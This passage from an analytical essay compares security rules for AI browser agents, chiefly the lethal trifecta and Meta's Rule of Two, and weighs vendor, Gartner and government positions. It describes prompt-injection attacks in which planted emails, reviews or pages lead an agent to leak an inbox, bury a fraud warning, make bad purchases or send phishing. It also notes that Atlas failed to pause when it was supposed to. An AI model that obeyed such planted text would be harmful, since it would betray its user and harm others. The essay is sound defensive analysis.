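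Vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. That is a sensible fix for a chatbot with only a few ways to send data out. But a browser can open any address on the web, so blocking every route would leave the agent unable to browse.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, and a review that triggers an unwanted purchase need not leak any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers both kinds of harm. It draws on the trifecta and on Chromium's rule of 2. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

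- A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it "can change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the rule with a spam message that contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the contents of the inbox. A developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read only trusted senders (removing A) or by running it in a test environment with no real data (removing B). The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may change from one pair of properties to another during a session.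 For example, it could search the web with no private data, then switch permanently to reading internal systems with outside communication turned off.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it added changes of state, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B may act freely, but only on systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

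The reply answers most of the objection, but it makes B harder to rule out. Signing out of every account doesn't remove B if the agent can still open local files or reach internal services, as agents did in Zenity's demonstrations. Ayzenberg's test also covers only the user's security. A hijacked agent that can't access anything belonging to its user could still post spam on other people's websites, a risk that Meta says the rule doesn't address.

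### Three tasks under both rules

The two rules often give the same answer, but they differ on some ordinary tasks:

| Task | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a public article while logged out | Allowed | Allowed, with A and C |
| Sorting email, with the ability to send | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Sorting email, with the ability only to move messages | Allowed | Needs supervision |
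| Buying from a marketplace | Forbidden | Needs supervision |

**Summarising an article** closely resembles Meta's example of a web research assistant, which runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's sessions. Both rules let the agent work alone, and there is little reason to object. The article may still mislead the agent into writing a false summary. Meta classes this harm as lower-consequence and leaves it to other defences.

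The user's own request can also reintroduce private data. Someone who asks whether an article's advice applies to a person with a particular illness has told the agent something sensitive, and text planted in the article could make the agent send it elsewhere. Meta's limit on private information covers only what the agent can access "beyond the initial prompt", and Meta would have the developer tell users how the agent might share their data. A strict reading of the trifecta already rules out this version of the task.

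An agent that sorts email through an ordinary webmail page can also press "Reply", so it has all three elements of the trifecta. If the developer instead gives it only a tool that moves messages between folders, it can't send anything out and no longer meets the trifecta's conditions. But a planted email could still make the agent file a bank's fraud warning where the user will never look, while the attacker empties the account by other means. The trifecta doesn't cover this harm because no data leaves the mailbox.

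Moving a message changes state, so under Meta's wording the folder-only agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's email example restricts only sending and doesn't discuss filing. If the wording applies as written, the user must approve each move, which makes the agent of little use for sorting 300 messages. The rule doesn't distinguish between archiving a newsletter, which the user can undo, and deleting it permanently. A sensible developer would probably let the agent archive anything except messages from banks and have it keep a list of what it moved. That would be useful and fairly safe, but hard to call supervision in Meta's sense.

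An agent buying from a marketplace reads listings and reviews written by strangers, uses an account with a saved card, and spends money when it places an order. The trifecta forbids the task. The Rule of Two allows it if the user confirms the purchase, as in Meta's example of a travel assistant, which needs confirmation for every booking or deposit. Confirming a purchase is a small burden for someone at the keyboard, but a larger one for someone who has left a standing instruction, such as reordering the same £8 filter every three months. Both rules are just as strict when the user has named the product or code enforces a price limit.

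The trifecta also leaves out harmful actions other than leaking data. Suppose software confines a narrower shopping agent to one marketplace and blocks messages, reviews and outside addresses. The agent can send an attacker little beyond the name and address that come with an order, but it can still buy a worthless product from a merchant whose listing contains planted instructions.

The Rule of Two has a gap because it counts properties one session at a time. A logged-out session could read the reviews and choose a product, and a fresh session could then sign in and buy it. If the second session never displays a review, it has only B and C, so the rule lets it act without supervision. But a malicious review may have determined which product the first session chose. Information-flow control would keep that choice marked as untrusted in the second session. Meta's rule doesn't include this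 marking, so a developer who splits a task this way should treat anything passed between sessions as untrustworthy input.

### Blocking the browsers altogether

Some advice to organisations is stricter than either rule. In December 2025 the technology advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, in which Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Gartner considered partial measures, such as blocking email functions, but judged them insufficient, as Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure* reports.

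Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several reasons for the pause besides prompt injection, including agents that book the wrong flights through faulty reasoning, confidential data that reaches an AI company's servers, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them. A perfect defence against prompt injection would fix none of these problems. Gartner expected erroneous actions to remain a concern and suggested that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block the browsers for longer.

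It is unclear whether Gartner still gives this advice. At the firm's security conference in June 2026, Watts listed prompt injection among four threats where attackers have a significant advantage, and Xu spoke about securing the agents that companies build or adopt. Gartner (2026) neither repeated nor withdrew the advice on browsers in its published highlights from the first day. Xu assumed that companies are adopting agents of some kind, but a company can do that and still block agentic browsers.

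Critics attacked the ban mainly as impractical. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it a futile attempt to police a technology that had already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser. Employees may get around a ban, but that doesn't make the browsers safer, and a company that can't stop employees from using an agent may still be able to keep it away from payroll.

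Government agencies have given similar advice about AI agents in general. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks. According to the summary in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

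Summarising a public article fits that description. Sorting a company mailbox almost certainly doesn't, even if a person approves each step. The agencies are therefore stricter than Meta here. An agent in an employee's signed-in browser starts with the kind of broad access the agencies warn against.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had already published a post in which David C argued that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and that designers should limit the damage. He also made a point that vendors seldom mention, which is that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate the risk left after all the precautions.

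### The case for letting agents work

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, set out the makers' case the day after Atlas launched in October 2025. Willison quotes his statement at length and answers it point by point. Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expected attackers to invest heavily in it. OpenAI combined many partial defences: training, overlapping guardrails, detection, and rapid response systems for blocking attack campaigns as it learned of them. Users would also get controls to match the risk. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for anything that didn't need an account, and signed-in mode for well-defined actions on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping basket. He considered "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" a risky request.

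The argument for rapid response is strong, and Willison accepts it. OpenAI runs the model for all its users, so it can spot a new attack on a few of them and protect the rest. David C similarly recommends monitoring because failed attempts leave traces, but neither measure protects the people an attack reaches first.

Willison is less persuaded by layered defences. He expects a motivated attacker to find any attack that is still possible, even if it is harder, and he worries that talk of layers creates false confidence. He also tried Atlas's Watch Mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away. On GitHub and on a banking site, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. This was an informal check in the product's first days, but it shows why a promised confirmation shouldn't count as protection until someone has tested it.

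OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, but agent makers still rely on layered defenses and have grown more confident in them. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, took this as a sign of how much the company trusts the mode.

A maker could argue that such a product obeys the Rule of Two, because Meta accepts "another reliable means of validation" in place of human approval. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could provide that validation, but for now it prefers human approval and conventional software limits. Meta also intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The makers and Meta therefore disagree mainly about whether today's classifiers are reliable enough. The makers' best evidence is their own browser tests, which found attack success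 rates at or near zero.

### Finer rules

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the choice developers have faced so far. The most restrictive products give the agent a little information about a page in a fixed format, which severely limits what it can do. The least restrictive let it use the browser as a person would, which undermines decades of work on browser security.

Zverev and colleagues argue that this choice is partly a result of coarse rules, such as an origin rule that interrupts when a user asks an agent to collect laptop specifications from several retailers in a note-taking app. The trifecta rule would also flag this task if the app holds the user's private notes and the retailers' pages contain reviews. Under SPIDES, the agent can save the specifications without asking if it takes them from retailers on the user's trusted list and doesn't look at the reviews.

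This is closer to the Rule of Two than it may appear, because hiding the reviews removes property A and so lets the agent keep B and C. Meta's example of an internal coding agent similarly filters the agent's data by author. The rule lets developers decide how to remove a property, and SPIDES removes it for part of a page at a time.

David C passes on a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a customer's review could then do only what that customer may do, so it couldn't charge the user's card. An agent that has read a stranger's email couldn't move anything in the mailbox, so this rule covers the hidden fraud warning that the trifecta misses.

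Taken literally, though, it would also stop the agent from buying anything after reading the shop's own text, because a shop isn't allowed to place orders for a customer. SPIDES avoids this by having the user list the operators they trust.

Finer rules restore much less autonomy when a task, such as sorting email by content, requires the agent to use what strangers wrote. Once the agent reads one of those messages, SPIDES requires approval for each later click in the mailbox, much as Meta's wording does. Finer rules help mostly in tasks like the laptop comparison, where the agent can do without the untrusted text nearby.

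A user can also apply the trifecta rule today by opening a separate browser profile and not signing in to any accounts, while SPIDES needs labels that website operators have not written. The SPIDES results are a good reason for developers not to treat coarse rules as permanent, but they give users no reason to relax those rules on today's sites.

### Two questions of fact

Makers and sceptics disagree partly about how often attacks succeed. Makers cite their own tests, while sceptics cite tests in which attackers adapt to the defences. According to Willison, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences this way, and the attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. The 500 participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. Those defences are older than the safeguards now in products, so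 the result doesn't refute the makers' recent figures, but it is a reason to treat those figures with caution.

How much autonomy an agent should have also depends on the number of hostile pages. At the June conference, Xu said that indirect injection is hard to automate because someone has to plant each malicious website or email by hand. That may be true of an attack on one company's private agent, but it seems too optimistic for agents in general, since spammers long ago automated sending email and posting fake reviews.

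More data would not settle the whole question. Willison has written that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, and he would presumably say the same of a somewhat higher figure. He is considering a persistent attacker, while a maker's average describes the risk to a typical user, so he and the maker can both be right about the same product.

The other factual question is how well people supervise agents. The Rule of Two depends heavily on this, because nearly every attractive use of a signed-in agent needs all three properties and therefore a person's approval. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, but gives no figure for how often this happens. The evidence on permission prompts, including the 93% that Claude Code's users approve, is discouraging but not decisive. If people catch few hijacked actions, the Rule of Two would in practice permit what the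 trifecta forbids, and Meta's position would be almost the same as the makers'.

### Who should carry the remaining risk?

Even if everyone agreed that a signed-in agent would be hijacked once in 100,000 tasks, they could still disagree about whether to release it, because the maker earns money from every task while the user loses money when the agent is hijacked.

OpenAI would leave that choice to users. Stuckey compared the situation with computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison replied that average users never learned to avoid viruses, and that efforts to stop them have been much more successful on phones, where the platform tightly restricts what software can do. He thinks it is unfair to make users responsible for security decisions, such as judging when signed-in mode is safe.

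David C fears that language models will repeat the history of SQL injection. Developers built databases into websites for years before most of them dealt with the problem. Attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. Much of the harm in that decade fell on people whose data leaked, few of whom had any say in how the websites were built.

The freedom to accept a risk is more meaningful for a company than for a home user, because a company has a security chief who can read Gartner's report, restrict the agent to a few sites, keep logs and answer for the result. A home user has only a settings page and the maker's assurances. David C's advice that whoever owns the risk should know it can't be eliminated assumes that there is someone like the security chief to own it.

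Stuckey's long-term goal is for users to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. Willison points out that he would lend a friend his signed-in browser only because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, and an AI system can't be held accountable that way. The company that makes the agent can be, however. If it believed its own near-zero hijacking figures, it could promise to reimburse users whose agents are hijacked, and it would pay little if the figures are right. This would shift the risk to the company, which is best able to measure and reduce it.

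Reimbursement would not reach everyone harmed by a hijacked agent, however. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, a hijacked agent sent phishing messages from its user's WhatsApp account, and Meta gives a similar example of a hijacked email assistant that might send them to the user's friends. The friends never chose the agent or saw a warning about it, and a user who accepts a risk to their own money can't accept one on their friends' behalf. This is a good reason to restrict what an agent may send, even when its user would rather not be asked for approval.
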